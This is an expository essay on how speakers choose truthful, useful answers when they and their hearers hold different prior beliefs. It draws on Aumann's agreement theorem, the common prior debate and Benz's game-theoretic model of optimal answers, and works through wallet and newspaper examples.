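# Truthful answers when speaker and hearer hold different priors

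## What does it mean to share evidence but not beliefs?

When one person asks another for information, the answer matters mostly for its effect on what the asker does. Two fields study answers this way: game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on several people, and formal pragmatics, the part of linguistics that models how people use sentences. In both, an informed speaker chooses a sentence based on what the hearer, who asked the question, will do after hearing it. In the simplest models, the speaker wants the hearer to decide well, and the two would agree about everything if they knew the same facts. Difficulties arise when they share a goal, and perhaps the same evidence, but weigh that evidence differently because they started from different opinions.

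### The two-world case

A woman has lost her wallet. She left it in either a café or a library, and she can reach only one before closing time. A friend spent the day with her. They have gone over the day together and remember the same things, but he gives the café a probability of 0.8 and she gives it 0.3. She asks him where to look, so he is the speaker and she is the hearer. He wants only for her to find the wallet.

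A *world* is one complete way the relevant facts could be. There are two here. The wallet is in the café in world 1 and in the library in world 2. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. A person's *prior* is the set of probabilities, adding up to 1, that the person gives to the worlds before taking in some particular evidence. Priors are relative to that evidence, so the two friends' probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, which already reflect a whole day of evidence, are also their priors for anything they learn next.

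To get from beliefs to action one needs a decision problem. In the standard account, as Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, sets it out, this consists of a set of actions, a set of states the world might be in, and a rule that gives the consequence of every action in every state. The decision maker values each consequence with a number, its utility or payoff, written u(a, w) for action a in world w. The expected utility of an action is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the person's probabilities:

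EU(a) = Σ P(w) · u(a, w), summed over all worlds w.

A rational decision maker takes the action with the highest expected utility. If finding the wallet is worth 1 and not finding it is worth 0, the case looks like this:

| Action | Payoff in world 1 | Payoff in world 2 | Expected utility, hearer's prior | Expected utility, speaker's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try the café | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
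| Try the library | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Without the speaker's input, the hearer would go to the library. The speaker thinks this is a bad choice, with a one in five chance of success. They agree on what counts as success, and neither has made an arithmetic error.

New evidence changes probabilities by *conditioning*. A person who learns a proposition E drops every world in which E is false and scales up the probabilities of the remaining worlds until they add up to 1. In symbols, P(w | E) = P(w) / P(E) for each world w in E. With only two worlds, any evidence that rules one out settles the question, so representing weaker evidence requires more detailed worlds that include what a witness would report. Suppose that a waiter remembers a wallet on a table, and that both friends think such a memory is three times as likely if the wallet is in the café as if it is in the library. Conditioning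 on this memory multiplies each friend's odds on the café by three. The speaker's odds go from 4 to 1 up to 12 to 1, a probability of about 0.92. The hearer's go from 3 to 7 up to 9 to 7, a probability of about 0.56, so she too would now try the café.

The speaker's odds were about 9.3 times the hearer's before the waiter spoke, and they still are afterwards. Any evidence that both people read in the same way multiplies their odds by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds stays the same. It follows that if the two friends agree on how likely each event of the day was in either world, the gap between them must have existed before the day began.

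### Different evidence and different priors

Most everyday disagreement arises more simply, because people have seen different things. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) gives an example in which talking removes the disagreement completely. Two people treat every possible weighting of a coin as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3; the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw. Both then have one head and one tail to go on, so they move to 1/2.

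The game theorist Robert Aumann proved a general result behind the example. Suppose two people have the same prior, each conditions it on their own information, and their resulting probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them. Then the two probabilities are equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition. Both people must know the two probabilities, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows this, and so on without end. According to Aumann, two people who tell each other their probabilities, and trust each other, meet this condition.

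The proof shows where the common prior is needed. A person's information divides the possible worlds into cells. The person can tell which cell contains the actual world, but can't tell the worlds within that cell apart. Let C be the smallest proposition that is common knowledge. C is made up of whole cells for each person. If it is common knowledge that the first person's probability for an event A is q₁ and the second person's is q₂, then the first person's probability for A is q₁ in each of their cells inside C. The probability of A given C is an average over those cells, so it is also q₁. The same argument for the second person's cells shows that it is q₂, so q₁ = q₂. This last step requires the probability of A given C to be the same number for both people. If their priors differ, it may not be, and the argument doesn't show that q₁ and q₂ are equal.

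Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely worlds, a, b, c and d, where the actual world is a. The first person can tell only whether the actual world is in {a, b} or {c, d}; the second can tell only whether it is in {a, b, c} or is d. The first person's probability for the event "a or d" is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. They can still differ because the second person cannot rule out c, and in c the first person would not know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1.

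Nothing of this kind helps with the wallet, because the friends have already shared all their evidence and both their probabilities. If the hearer thinks the speaker is a good judge of such things, his 0.8 is further evidence for her, but assume her 0.3 already takes that into account. Both probabilities are then common knowledge and both friends reason soundly, but they still disagree because the condition that they have the same prior is not met.

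The theorem therefore separates the two sources of disagreement fairly well. People with different priors may share all their evidence and be no closer to agreement, but people with the same prior can reach agreement without listing their evidence. In a second version of the coin example, both people make four tosses, neither knows how many the other made, and their probabilities are again 2/3 and 1/3. The listener can no longer infer from "1/3" what the other saw. But the two can revise their probabilities, announce the new ones and revise again, and Aumann writes that, by the theorem, this exchange continues until the figures are equal.

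### The dispute over the shared prior

Many economists would say that the wallet case, as described, cannot happen between rational people. This view goes back to John Harsanyi, who founded the theory of games in which players lack information about one another. In Aumann's account of it, people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities, so any difference must come from different information. Economists call this the Harsanyi doctrine or the common prior assumption. In the terms used here, it is the claim that rational people have a *shared prior*, a single probability distribution that each person conditions on their own evidence to get their beliefs.

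Expected utility theory does not require people with the same evidence to hold the same beliefs. Leonard Savage's axioms, from which most economists derive the theory, yield a separate probability distribution for each person, just as they yield separate utilities. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, accepts this and asks why economists let people differ in their utilities but hardly ever in their probabilities. He answers that utilities express tastes, which are personal, so it makes no sense to ask an expert what one's tastes should be. He also notes that it does make sense to ask an expert for a probability, and that people criticise one another for wishful thinking.

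Aumann also argues on practical grounds that a shared prior lets an economist study the effects of information alone, and that without one the theory loses most of its usefulness. He describes a zero-sum game in which two players with different priors can each expect to win 3. The same thing happens on a smaller scale if the speaker pays the hearer 0.55 for a ticket that pays 1 if the wallet turns up in the café. Each expects a profit of 0.25, although one can gain only what the other loses. Aumann suggests ruling out such bets with an axiom that risk-averse people with exactly the same information, whose rationality is common knowledge, never bet against each other. Later writers put the practical argument more bluntly. Ziv Hellman records the complaint that once priors may differ "anything is possible", and Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, remark that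 models with different priors place almost no restrictions on how one person's beliefs relate to another's.

These reasons for an economist to prefer one kind of model are not grounds for thinking the two friends irrational, as critics have argued. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Stephen Morris begins with Aumann's own question about utilities and probabilities and, according to Hédoin's summary, argues that most justifications for the assumption are pragmatic. Hédoin adds that the line between tastes and probabilities is arbitrary for this purpose, since a modeller free to choose people's preferences can also explain nearly anything. As for bets, people with differing opinions bet on sports results every week.

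Faruk Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) questions what it means to assume that rational people share a prior. Gul finds two possible readings of "prior". On the first, the prior is what people believed at an actual earlier time, before they received their separate information. It is then an ordinary belief, and nothing requires people to have held the same one. On the second, there was no such time. People have only their present beliefs, their beliefs about one another's beliefs, and so on, and the prior is a compact notation for all of these. The claim that rational people must share a prior then has no clear meaning.

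Aumann replied in the same year. Hédoin reports the reply as a small theorem. If people with the same information have the same probabilities, and they condition on anything new they learn, then they share a prior. Aumann holds that the earlier stage need never have happened, because axiomatic arguments regularly rest on hypothetical situations. The two friends have different priors that are common knowledge, and Aumann sees "no evidence or even argument that such a situation is tenable".

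This at least partly answers Gul's worry about the missing earlier stage. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, take up the same worry and characterise two local versions of the assumption for situations with no earlier stage. But Aumann's reply does little to persuade anyone who already doubted the doctrine, because his first premise, that the same information brings the same probabilities, is the doctrine itself. Hédoin calls the defence tautological for that reason.

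Another defence considers where priors come from. Robin Hanson (2006) argues that a person whose prior is consistent with his beliefs about its origin must think his own prior is special: it would have been different only if the chances of the relevant events had been different, while other people's priors vary without any such connection to the facts. Two people who agree enough about how each got a prior cannot both think this, so they must have the same prior. The argument is conditional, like Aumann's, but it is a bigger problem for the friends. If the speaker stands by his 0.8, he should be able to say why his way of forming opinions about lost wallets is better than hers, and it is not obvious that he can.

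Harsanyi's thesis also applies only to people who have had precisely the same information all their lives, and the friends have shared one day. His 0.8 and her 0.3 come from decades of losing and finding things, which neither could recount before closing time. A defender of the thesis can attribute the whole gap to those decades, but then Aumann's 1976 theorem applies, and the two figures should move once both are common knowledge. If they don't, someone has reasoned badly or the friends had no shared prior. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions do go on disagreeing, and he granted that this might count against Harsanyi. He did not think it conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors of the kind psychologists have documented. Either way, the speaker has to answer a hearer whose probability is 0.3 and will stay there.

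### When more evidence brings opinions together

On a more hopeful view, different priors matter only for a while. Mailath and Samuelson say that conditioning is commonly characterised this way, with the data eventually swamping the prior under natural conditions. Suppose that a series of witnesses each name the café or the library, independently of one another, and that each is right three times in four. Every witness for the café multiplies the odds on it by three, and every witness for the library divides them by three. Once the café is five witnesses ahead, the speaker's probability for it is about 0.999 and the hearer's about 0.990. His odds will always be 9.3 times hers, but the difference no longer matters to anything she might do.

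David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem of this type in 1962. If two people give probability zero to the same events and watch the same endless stream of data, each is certain that their forecasts of the rest of the stream will converge. This mild condition fails if one person has ruled out from the start something the other considers possible, since conditioning cannot raise a probability from zero.

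However, two people can agree about future data and still disagree about the world that produces them. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) studies two people with different priors who see the same infinite sequence of signals about some fact. If both are certain how to interpret the signals, their opinions about the fact converge under very mild conditions. If they are uncertain, their opinions may not converge. Suppose both friends give a probability of 0.2 that the witnesses have confused the two buildings and are wrong three times in four. After an endless run of testimony, three-quarters of it for the café, two explanations remain: the wallet is in the café and the witnesses are reliable, or it is in the library and they are confused. The speaker weighs these at 0.64 to 0.04 and ends with a probability of about 0.94 for the café.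 The hearer weighs them at 0.24 to 0.14 and ends at about 0.63. Both now give a probability of 0.75 that the next witness will name the café, and more testimony will not bring their opinions about the wallet closer.

In this example, the final gap shrinks as the doubt about the witnesses shrinks, but that does not hold in general. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) proved in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that vanishingly small uncertainty about how the signals arise can leave substantial and permanent differences of opinion.

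The hearer has only one friend to ask and must soon leave for one of two buildings. He could send her to the café by claiming to have seen the wallet there, though he did not. By his own probabilities, this would raise her chance of finding it from 0.2 to 0.8. What should he say to her, and can the best thing to say always be the truth?

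## How does an informed speaker find the best answer?

A speaker can compare sentences the way a hearer compares actions, by their expected payoffs, but he first has to predict how she will react to each sentence. *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers* (Benz 2004) turned this idea into a method for choosing answers, which Benz developed over the next few years, partly with Robert van Rooij. Their examples are small, such as a tourist asking where to buy a newspaper, and the speaker always wants what the hearer wants.

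### The support problem

A decision problem describes one person who has to act. To describe an answer, one needs a second person, who knows something and can speak. Benz calls the enlarged model a *support problem*. As Benz (2007), in *On Relevance Scale Approaches*, defines it, it has five parts:

- a finite set Ω of worlds;
- the speaker's probabilities Pₛ for those worlds at the moment when he answers;
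- the hearer's probabilities Pₕ before she hears the answer;
- the finite set of actions open to the hearer, with a fixed order of preference that she uses only to break ties;
- a payoff u(a, w) for each action a in each world w.

The speaker and hearer share one payoff function because they want the same outcome. Benz uses this shared function to represent the Cooperative Principle of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that participants in a conversation share a purpose.

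An answer in this model is a proposition. "At the station" stands for the set of worlds in which the station has what the hearer wants. *Optimal Assertions, and what they Implicate* (Benz and van Rooij, 2007) distinguishes sentences from propositions by adding a list of available sentences, a rule that assigns to each sentence the worlds in which it is true, and a cost of uttering each sentence. The cost is zero or tiny compared with the payoffs, so it matters only when two answers are otherwise equally good. *Outline of the Foundations for a Theory of Implicatures* (Benz, 2009) also assumes that every proposition has a sentence that expresses it, so the speaker can always put what he wants to convey into words.

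The speaker's probabilities are his own, but the hearer's decision problem is common knowledge, so he can work out how she would react to any answer. She reacts with a *literal update*, which means she conditions on what the sentence says and infers nothing from his choosing it over another.

The definition also includes a condition that ties the two people's probabilities together. Let K be the set of worlds to which the speaker gives a probability above zero, so that K contains everything he knows. Then for every proposition X,

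Pₛ(X) = Pₕ(X | K).

If the hearer learned everything the speaker knows, she would assign the same probabilities as he does. Benz derives this in the 2009 paper by assuming that the two share a prior and that the speaker knows at least as much as the hearer. Benz and van Rooij require only that the speaker is certain of whatever the hearer is certain of. The 2004 paper has no such condition.

The two friends looking for the wallet do not meet this condition. The speaker rules out neither building, so K contains both worlds, and conditioning on K leaves the hearer's probability at 0.3. The condition requires it to equal the speaker's 0.8. The speaker can still use Benz's method, since no step relies on the condition, but he lacks a guarantee that the condition would give him.

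### Working backwards

The speaker answers, then the hearer acts, and the payoff follows. To choose an answer, the speaker reasons in reverse, from the payoff to the action to the answer. Game theorists call this *backward induction*.

He begins with the hearer's choice. For each answer A that he might give, he works out what she would expect from each action once she had conditioned on A:

EUₕ(a | A) = Σ Pₕ(w | A) · u(a, w), summed over all worlds w.

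She takes the action for which this number is highest. If several actions tie, she takes the one that comes first in her order of preference. We call the action she takes a(A).

Next he asks what that action is worth, and here he uses his own probabilities:

EUₛ(A) = Σ Pₛ(w) · u(a(A), w), summed over all worlds w.

The speaker uses the hearer's beliefs to predict which action she will take after each answer, and his own beliefs to judge how good that action is. If he does not know how she breaks ties, he can average the values of the tied actions, weighting each by the chance that she picks that action. The 2009 version of the model works this way.

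The speaker then rules out every answer he is not certain of. A *truthful answer* is one with Pₛ(A) = 1. This restriction represents Grice's maxim of Quality, which forbids speakers to say what they do not believe to be true. In this form, the maxim excludes even an answer to which the speaker gives a probability of 0.99. Among the remaining answers, the *optimal answers* are those with the highest EUₛ.

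For the friends, EUₛ is 0.8 for "It's in the café" and 0.2 for "It's in the library" or for saying nothing. But he gives neither location probability 1. He is certain only that the wallet is in one of the two buildings, which she already knows. This uninformative answer is optimal because it is the only truthful one, and by his estimate, his honesty lowers her expected utility by 0.6. This could not happen with a shared prior, because telling everything one knows would always be at least as good as any other answer, true or false.

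The hearer in this procedure does not ask why the speaker said one thing and not another, though people do ask this. Some game theorists model that reasoning in rounds. A hearer takes sentences literally, a speaker picks the best sentence for such a hearer, the hearer reconsiders given how the speaker picks, and so on until neither has a reason to change. Benz (2009) argues that two people with a shared prior can stop after the speaker's first move. The speaker has already led the hearer to an action that is best given his information, which includes hers, so she could not gain by second-guessing him. A hearer who knows that their priors differ cannot be sure of this.

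### The newspaper example

A tourist in Amsterdam asks a passer-by where she can buy an Italian newspaper. The station and a shop called the Palace might sell them, but she only has time to visit one. She thinks the chance is 2/3 at the station and 1/3 at the Palace, and she treats the two as independent. Each place either has the newspaper or doesn't, so there are four possible worlds.

| World | Station has them | Palace has them | Hearer's probability |
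|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 2/9 |
| 2 | yes | no | 4/9 |
| 3 | no | yes | 1/9 |
| 4 | no | no | 2/9 |

Buying a newspaper is worth 1 and failing to buy one is worth 0. Without help, she would go to the station, with an expected payoff of 2/3.

Suppose the speaker knows both places have Italian newspapers. If he says "At the station", she keeps worlds 1 and 2. She is now certain that the station has them and still gives the Palace a chance of 1/3, so she goes to the station and succeeds. If he says "At the Palace", she keeps worlds 1 and 3, goes to the Palace and succeeds. If he gives the complete list, "At the station and at the Palace, but nowhere else", the two actions tie, and she succeeds whichever she chooses. By the speaker's probabilities, each of these answers is worth 1, the maximum.

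This agrees with ordinary judgement, since nobody would accuse a passer-by of holding something back because he named only the nearest shop. Linguists call such replies mention-some answers. Older theories required the speaker to give all the relevant information he had, so they could not easily explain why these answers are acceptable. If longer sentences are penalised slightly, the short answers rank above the complete list. Benz and van Rooij point out that this is close to Grice's advice not to say more than the occasion requires.

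The tourist might have other places in mind, so "At the station" might send her somewhere unexpected. Benz and van Rooij prove that this does no harm. Suppose she hears "At the station" and goes to a third shop. She was certain of success at the station, so she would choose the third shop only if she were certain of success there too. She must therefore have been certain all along that if the station has Italian newspapers, so does the third shop. By Benz and van Rooij's condition, the speaker is certain of that as well. Since he knows that the station has the newspapers, he knows that she will succeed at the third shop. The proof requires only that the hearer is never certain of something the speaker doubts, so the two can assign different probabilities to things they are uncertain about.

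The best answer may also be discouraging. Suppose the speaker knows only that the station has sold out. Without an answer, the tourist would go there and fail. "Not at the station" sends her to the Palace, where both of them put her chance of success at 1/3. Hearing this lowers her own estimate of her chance from 2/3 to 1/3, but no truthful answer can do better, because each one sends her to either the station or the Palace.

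The method measures only how an answer affects the hearer's decision, so it sometimes rates answers too highly. When both places have newspapers, saying nothing is also worth 1, because the tourist would have gone to the station anyway. In the 2004 paper, Benz addresses this by treating a question as having its own goal, a complete answer, which a larger goal can override. Someone who asks where coral reefs grow, with no further plan, expects the full list. Someone in Berlin who asks where to buy a ticket for the next train to Potsdam has a plan, and will be content to hear of one ticket office, to be handed a ticket, or to learn that nobody is checking tickets today. The last two responses serve goals progressively further from the question, but Benz thinks they differ from an ordinary partial answer only in degree.

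### Choosing by relevance instead

To use backward induction, the speaker has to simulate the hearer's choice after every possible answer. An easier rule, which combines Grice's maxims to be truthful, informative and relevant, is to give the most relevant answer you believe to be true. If relevance depends only on the hearer's decision problem, which both people know, both can rank the possible answers before anyone speaks. The hearer could then work out what the speaker meant from the answer's place in the ranking.

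Grice did not say how to measure relevance. Statisticians had a measure that looked suitable, which they had devised for a different purpose. Benz illustrates it with an oil company that plans to build a platform off Alaska and could build one off Brazil instead. Before it commits itself, it can pay for more exploration. A finding that confirms the plan brings the company no gain, since it would have built in Alaska anyway. The company gains only from findings that change its mind. Let a* be the action that the decision maker would take without new information. The *sample value of information* of a proposition A is the advantage, once A is known, of the action that is then best over a*:

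SV(A) = max EU(a | A) − EU(a* | A), with the maximum over all actions a.

Van Rooij proposed this as a measure of how relevant an answer is. He started from the view, which Benz shares, that people ask questions in order to solve decision problems, and he found it natural to count a helpful remark as relevant when it makes the other person change her mind. He later replaced the measure with another, the *utility value*, which is the rise in what the decision maker can expect:

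UV(A) = max EU(a | A) − max EU(a).

Benz and van Rooij leave out the subtraction when they define utility value. That shifts every answer's score by the same amount and leaves the ranking as it was. For the tourist, whose a* is going to the station, the two measures give these values:

| Answer | Chance at the station | Chance at the Palace | Sample value | Utility value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At the station" | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
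| "At the Palace" | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "At both" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| "Not at the station" | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

If both places have newspapers, the first three answers are true and equally useful. But by sample value, only "At the Palace" is relevant, because only that answer changes where the tourist goes. This measure makes sense for an oil company deciding what a survey is worth. It is an odd guide for a passer-by answering the tourist, since he would have to avoid mentioning the station just because she was already inclined to go there.

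Utility value fixes this problem but creates another. The three answers now tie at 1/3, as they should, but "Not at the station" scores −1/3, below the 0 for saying nothing. A speaker who knew only that the station had sold out and followed this ranking would say nothing and let the tourist walk there in vain. As Benz puts it in the 2004 paper, utility value in effect advises the speaker to raise the hearer's hopes as far as possible. Ignoring the minus sign and counting any large change in her expectations as relevant gives "Not at the station" a positive score, but Benz shows that this repair fails too.

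Van Rooij also proposed a simpler ordering, in which an answer is better the more actions it eliminates as candidates for the best one. This ordering ranks "At the station but not at the Palace" above "At the station" because the longer answer eliminates more actions. But the tourist gains nothing from the addition, because she needs to know one action that will succeed, and a list of those that will fail is less useful to her.

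Arthur Merin's measure is older than these and comes from the way scientists weigh data. A rising barometer is evidence for sunshine to the extent that barometers rise more often before sunshine than before rain. The *argumentative force* of evidence E for a hypothesis H is

log( P(E | H) / P(E | not H) ).

By Merin's measure, the waiter's memory of a wallet on a café table had a force of log 3 for both friends. Merin saw conversation as largely a contest in which a speaker tries to persuade the other person of H, and his measure is sensible for that purpose. An advocate with several true things to say would do well to choose the one with the greatest force. But a passer-by who wants the tourist to find a newspaper has no hypothesis to promote. If he picked whichever truth changed her beliefs the most, he could mislead her badly without saying anything false.

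Benz criticizes all these proposals for evaluating information only from the receiver's side. They do so because they come from theories in which no speaker provides the information. In such a theory, an oil company deciding where to drill learns from nature, not from someone who chooses what to reveal and has an opinion about where it should drill.

### A true answer that leads to the wrong shop

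The fault is most serious when the speaker knows something that makes an encouraging remark true but pointless. In one example, a strike in Amsterdam has made foreign newspapers scarce. The speaker and hearer both know that the station is slightly more likely than the Palace to have Italian newspapers. The speaker then learns that the Palace has received British newspapers. These have their own delivery service, which strikes rarely affect, so he learns nothing about the Italian ones.

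Suppose the hearer gives Italian newspapers a probability of 0.45 at the station and 0.40 at the Palace. She gives British newspapers at the Palace a probability of 0.5, independently of the rest, and there are no other foreign newspapers. The speaker can truthfully say "The Palace got British newspapers". This doesn't change her probabilities for Italian newspapers, so she goes to the station. He can also truthfully say "The Palace got foreign newspapers". She gave that a probability of 0.7, and it must be true if the Palace has Italian newspapers, so her probability of finding them there rises to 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57, and she goes to the Palace.

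"Foreign newspapers" scores about 0.12 on both sample value and utility value, while "British newspapers" and silence score 0 on both. The vague statement is therefore the most relevant of the three. But the speaker knows why it is true, and he still puts the Palace at 0.40 and the station at 0.45. The statement therefore sends the hearer to the Palace, which the speaker considers the worse choice. The harm is greater in the 2004 version of the story, because the speaker also knows that the Palace has no Italian newspapers.

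A speaker who uses backward induction avoids the mistake without a special rule. The speaker foresees that "foreign newspapers" will lead the hearer to the Palace, values the Palace at 0.40, and prefers an answer that leads the hearer to the station.

We can't simply declare "foreign newspapers" irrelevant, because it is the right answer in a slightly different case. Suppose the speaker has heard only that foreign newspapers reached the Palace, and doesn't know which. Then his own probability that Italian ones are there is also 0.57, and he should tell the hearer what he heard. The two cases differ in what the speaker knows, but the hearer's decision problem is the same in both, so any measure computed from it must give the sentence the same score.

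### Benz's impossibility result

Benz built a general argument on these two cases. His 2007 paper sets out four conditions that a good measure of relevance should meet. Let A be an answer at least as specific as B, so that every world in A is also in B.

1. If every action has the same expected utility after A as after B, then A and B are equally relevant.
2. If no action that is best after B is still best after A, then A is more relevant than B.
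3. A is never less relevant than B.
4. A speaker who gives a most relevant truthful answer does not mislead the hearer. An answer is *misleading* if it leads her to an action that is not best by the speaker's beliefs.

The newspaper example motivates condition 1, since extra detail that makes no difference to any action should not count. Condition 2 ensures that a speaker has something relevant to say whenever his silence would let the hearer make a mistake. Condition 3 comes from the British newspapers. If saying everything the speaker knows is no more relevant than silence, no vaguer version of it should be more relevant than silence either.

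According to Benz's lemma, no measure meets all four. His proof uses four worlds. The hearer gives a probability of 4/14 to each of worlds 1 and 2, and 3/14 to each of worlds 3 and 4. Going to the station succeeds in worlds 1 and 2, and going to the Palace succeeds in worlds 3 and 4. Three answers matter:

| Answer | Chance at the station | Chance at the Palace | Hearer goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
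| Nothing | 4/7 | 3/7 | station |
| "World 1 or 3" | 4/7 | 3/7 | station |
| "World 1, 3 or 4" | 2/5 | 3/5 | Palace |

"World 1 or 3" leaves both chances as they were, so by condition 1 it is exactly as relevant as saying nothing. "World 1, 3 or 4" is more specific than saying nothing and less specific than "World 1 or 3". Condition 3 requires its relevance to lie between theirs, which are equal, so all three must be equally relevant. But "World 1, 3 or 4" changes the best action from the station to the Palace, so by condition 2 it is more relevant than saying nothing, which is a contradiction.

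The example also shows how the conflict harms a hearer. A speaker who knows that the actual world is 1, 3 or 4 should say so, because this raises the hearer's chance from 2/5 to 3/5. A speaker who knows that it is 1 or 3 can truthfully say the same sentence but should not, because it lowers her chance from 4/7 to 3/7. The sentence has the highest sample value for both speakers.

Benz presents the lemma as a proof that maximising relevance must sometimes mislead. The argument shows something slightly different, because the contradiction follows from conditions 1 to 3 alone. If we drop condition 1, the other three can hold together. We can call an answer decisive if some action is best in every world the answer leaves open. Suppose all decisive answers share the top rank, and the others are ranked by how improbable the hearer finds them. "At the station", "At the Palace" and the complete list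 then tie, as they should. When the speaker has no decisive answer, the full statement of what he knows ranks first, and with a shared prior it never misleads. But he must then report everything he knows, British newspapers included, whether or not it bears on her choice.

Without a shared prior, even that ranking fails, as does every other ranking computed from the hearer's decision problem. In the same four-world example, suppose the hearer could face either of two speakers, who both know only that the world is 1 or 3. One gives world 1 a probability of 4/7, as the hearer would, and wants her to go to the station. The other gives it 1/5 and wants her to go to the Palace. The same answers are truthful for both speakers, so any such ranking puts the same answers on top for both. Each of those answers sends her to one place, and one of the two speakers thinks it is the wrong one. Benz notes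 that his earlier chapter *Utility and Relevance of Answers* (2006) contains a proof for speakers and hearers whose expectations differ in this way.

The hearer's view still matters. In one of the 2004 examples, the speaker knows no more than the tourist about which shop has Italian newspapers, but he knows that a man named van den Berg made the morning's deliveries. He also knows that she can tell from the driver's name where the newspapers went. He can't infer anything about the shops from the name himself, but mentioning it is the best thing he can do for her. To see this, he has to consider what she would infer from the name and whether it would help her choose better.

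### Leaving things unsaid

The relevance rule also makes wrong predictions about how hearers interpret answers. If speakers always gave the most relevant true answer, a hearer could conclude that anything more relevant that they left out was false. Grice's best-known example shows that people do not reason this way. A passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol, "There is a garage round the corner." Anyone would take this to mean that the garage is open. By the rule, the driver should infer that it is closed, because saying it was open would have raised her expectations further and so been more relevant. *Game Theoretic Approaches to Pragmatics* (Benz and Stevens, 2018) attributes such wrong predictions to the same omission as before: relevance scales do not represent what the speaker and hearer believe about each other.

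Benz and van Rooij use backward induction to derive the right inference. In their version, walking to the garage is worth 10 if it has petrol and −1 if it does not, and staying put is worth 0. The driver will walk there if she thinks the chance of petrol is better than 1 in 11. A passer-by who knew that the garage was shut would foresee a wasted walk, so he would not mention the garage. So if she can assume that he knows whether it is open and chose his answer to help her, she can conclude that it is open.

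She does this extra reasoning after the literal update, and it doesn't change what she does. She was already going to walk to the garage, and now she also knows that she will find petrol there. Her conclusion depends heavily on him wanting the same things for her as she does and knowing which action is best.

### Whether people reason about the asker's goal

Backward induction is a standard for good answers, but people may not actually carry it out in everyday conversation. The available evidence concerns a weaker claim, that people take the purpose of a question into account when they use and understand answers. Benz and van Rooij discuss experiments on how hearers interpret answers. "John or Mary came to the party" usually suggests that they did not both come, but not if someone has just asked whether at least one of them came. On one theory, readers draw the "not both" conclusion automatically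 and withdraw it where it doesn't fit, which should take extra time, while on another they draw it only where the question makes it matter. Three sets of reading-time experiments between 2003 and 2006, by Noveck and Posada, by Bott and Noveck, and by Breheny, Katsos and Williams, favoured the second theory. Benz and van Rooij think these results support their approach but are not conclusive.

Replies to yes/no questions are a natural place to look, because one word is enough to answer them. A waiter who has no iced tea could just say "No." If he adds that there is iced coffee, he must have guessed what the customer was trying to decide. He probably would not add that there is soup, though that is just as true and would be just as much news to her. A speaker who worked backwards from her choice would mention the iced coffee and leave out the soup, but so would one who ranked the items on the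 menu by their relevance to her. The two methods give different answers only in cases like the Amsterdam strike, where the speaker knows that an encouraging truth would lead the hearer to the wrong choice.

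## When does a shared prior guarantee a truthful answer?

In the wallet case, the friend would help most, by his own probabilities, by claiming to have seen the wallet in the café. He would gain nothing by this claim if the two friends shared a prior. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.3 that the wallet is in the café, and then only he hears that the waiter remembers a wallet on a table, which raises his probability to 9/16, or about 0.56. If he tells her about the waiter, her probability also rises to 9/16, and she tries the café. If he claims to have seen the wallet himself, she becomes certain, but she still tries the café, and her chance of finding the wallet there is still 9/16 by his probabilities.

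The exaggeration is pointless because the true report already leads her to the action he would choose. This happens in every support problem that meets the condition Benz derives from a shared prior:

Pₛ(X) = Pₕ(X | K) for every proposition X.

An answer that states K tells the hearer everything the speaker knows, so we can call it the *full answer*.

### The proof

Let M be the expected payoff, by the speaker's probabilities, of the best action open to the hearer.

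1. No answer is worth more than M. Whatever he says, true or false, she will take one of the available actions, and by his probabilities none of them is worth more than M.
2. The full answer is worth M. When she conditions on K, her probability for each world w becomes Pₕ(w | K), which by the condition equals Pₛ(w). She now has his beliefs, so she expects the same from each action as he does, and she takes one that is worth M. If several actions tie for her, they tie for him too.
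3. The full answer is truthful. K contains every world to which he gives a probability above zero, so Pₛ(K) = 1.

It follows that no lie does better for the speaker than telling the hearer everything he knows. Benz doesn't draw this conclusion, because he compares truthful answers only with one another, but the first step covers false answers too. The result doesn't require anyone to detect or punish lies, and it holds even though the hearer believes anything she has not already ruled out.

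The speaker doesn't need to know what the hearer believes unless he wants to give a partial answer. The proof requires only that the condition holds, because after hearing K she will have his beliefs, whatever hers were before.

### Which truthful answers are good enough

Reporting everything one knows takes a long time, and a shorter answer is usually just as good. Benz derives a corollary that the optimal answers are exactly the truthful answers that do not mislead. Since K is worth M, any other optimal answer must be worth M too. A truthful answer is worth M if it can lead only to actions that are best by the speaker's beliefs. If it has some chance of leading to a worse action, its value is an average that includes a number below M, so it is not optimal.

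The four-world example that Benz used against relevance measures also illustrates the corollary. The station is the right choice in worlds 1 and 2, to which the hearer gives 4/14 each, and the Palace in worlds 3 and 4, to which she gives 3/14 each. A speaker who knows only that the world is 1 or 3 has four truthful answers:

| Answer | Hearer's chance at the station | She goes to | Value by the speaker's probabilities |
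|---|---|---|---|
| "World 1 or 3" | 4/7 | station | 4/7 |
| "World 1, 2 or 3" | 8/11 | station | 4/7 |
| "World 1, 3 or 4" | 2/5 | Palace | 3/7 |
| Nothing | 4/7 | station | 4/7 |

Three of the four answers are optimal. The fourth is true but sends the hearer to the wrong shop. So when speaker and hearer share a prior, telling the whole truth is safe, but telling only part of it can still mislead.

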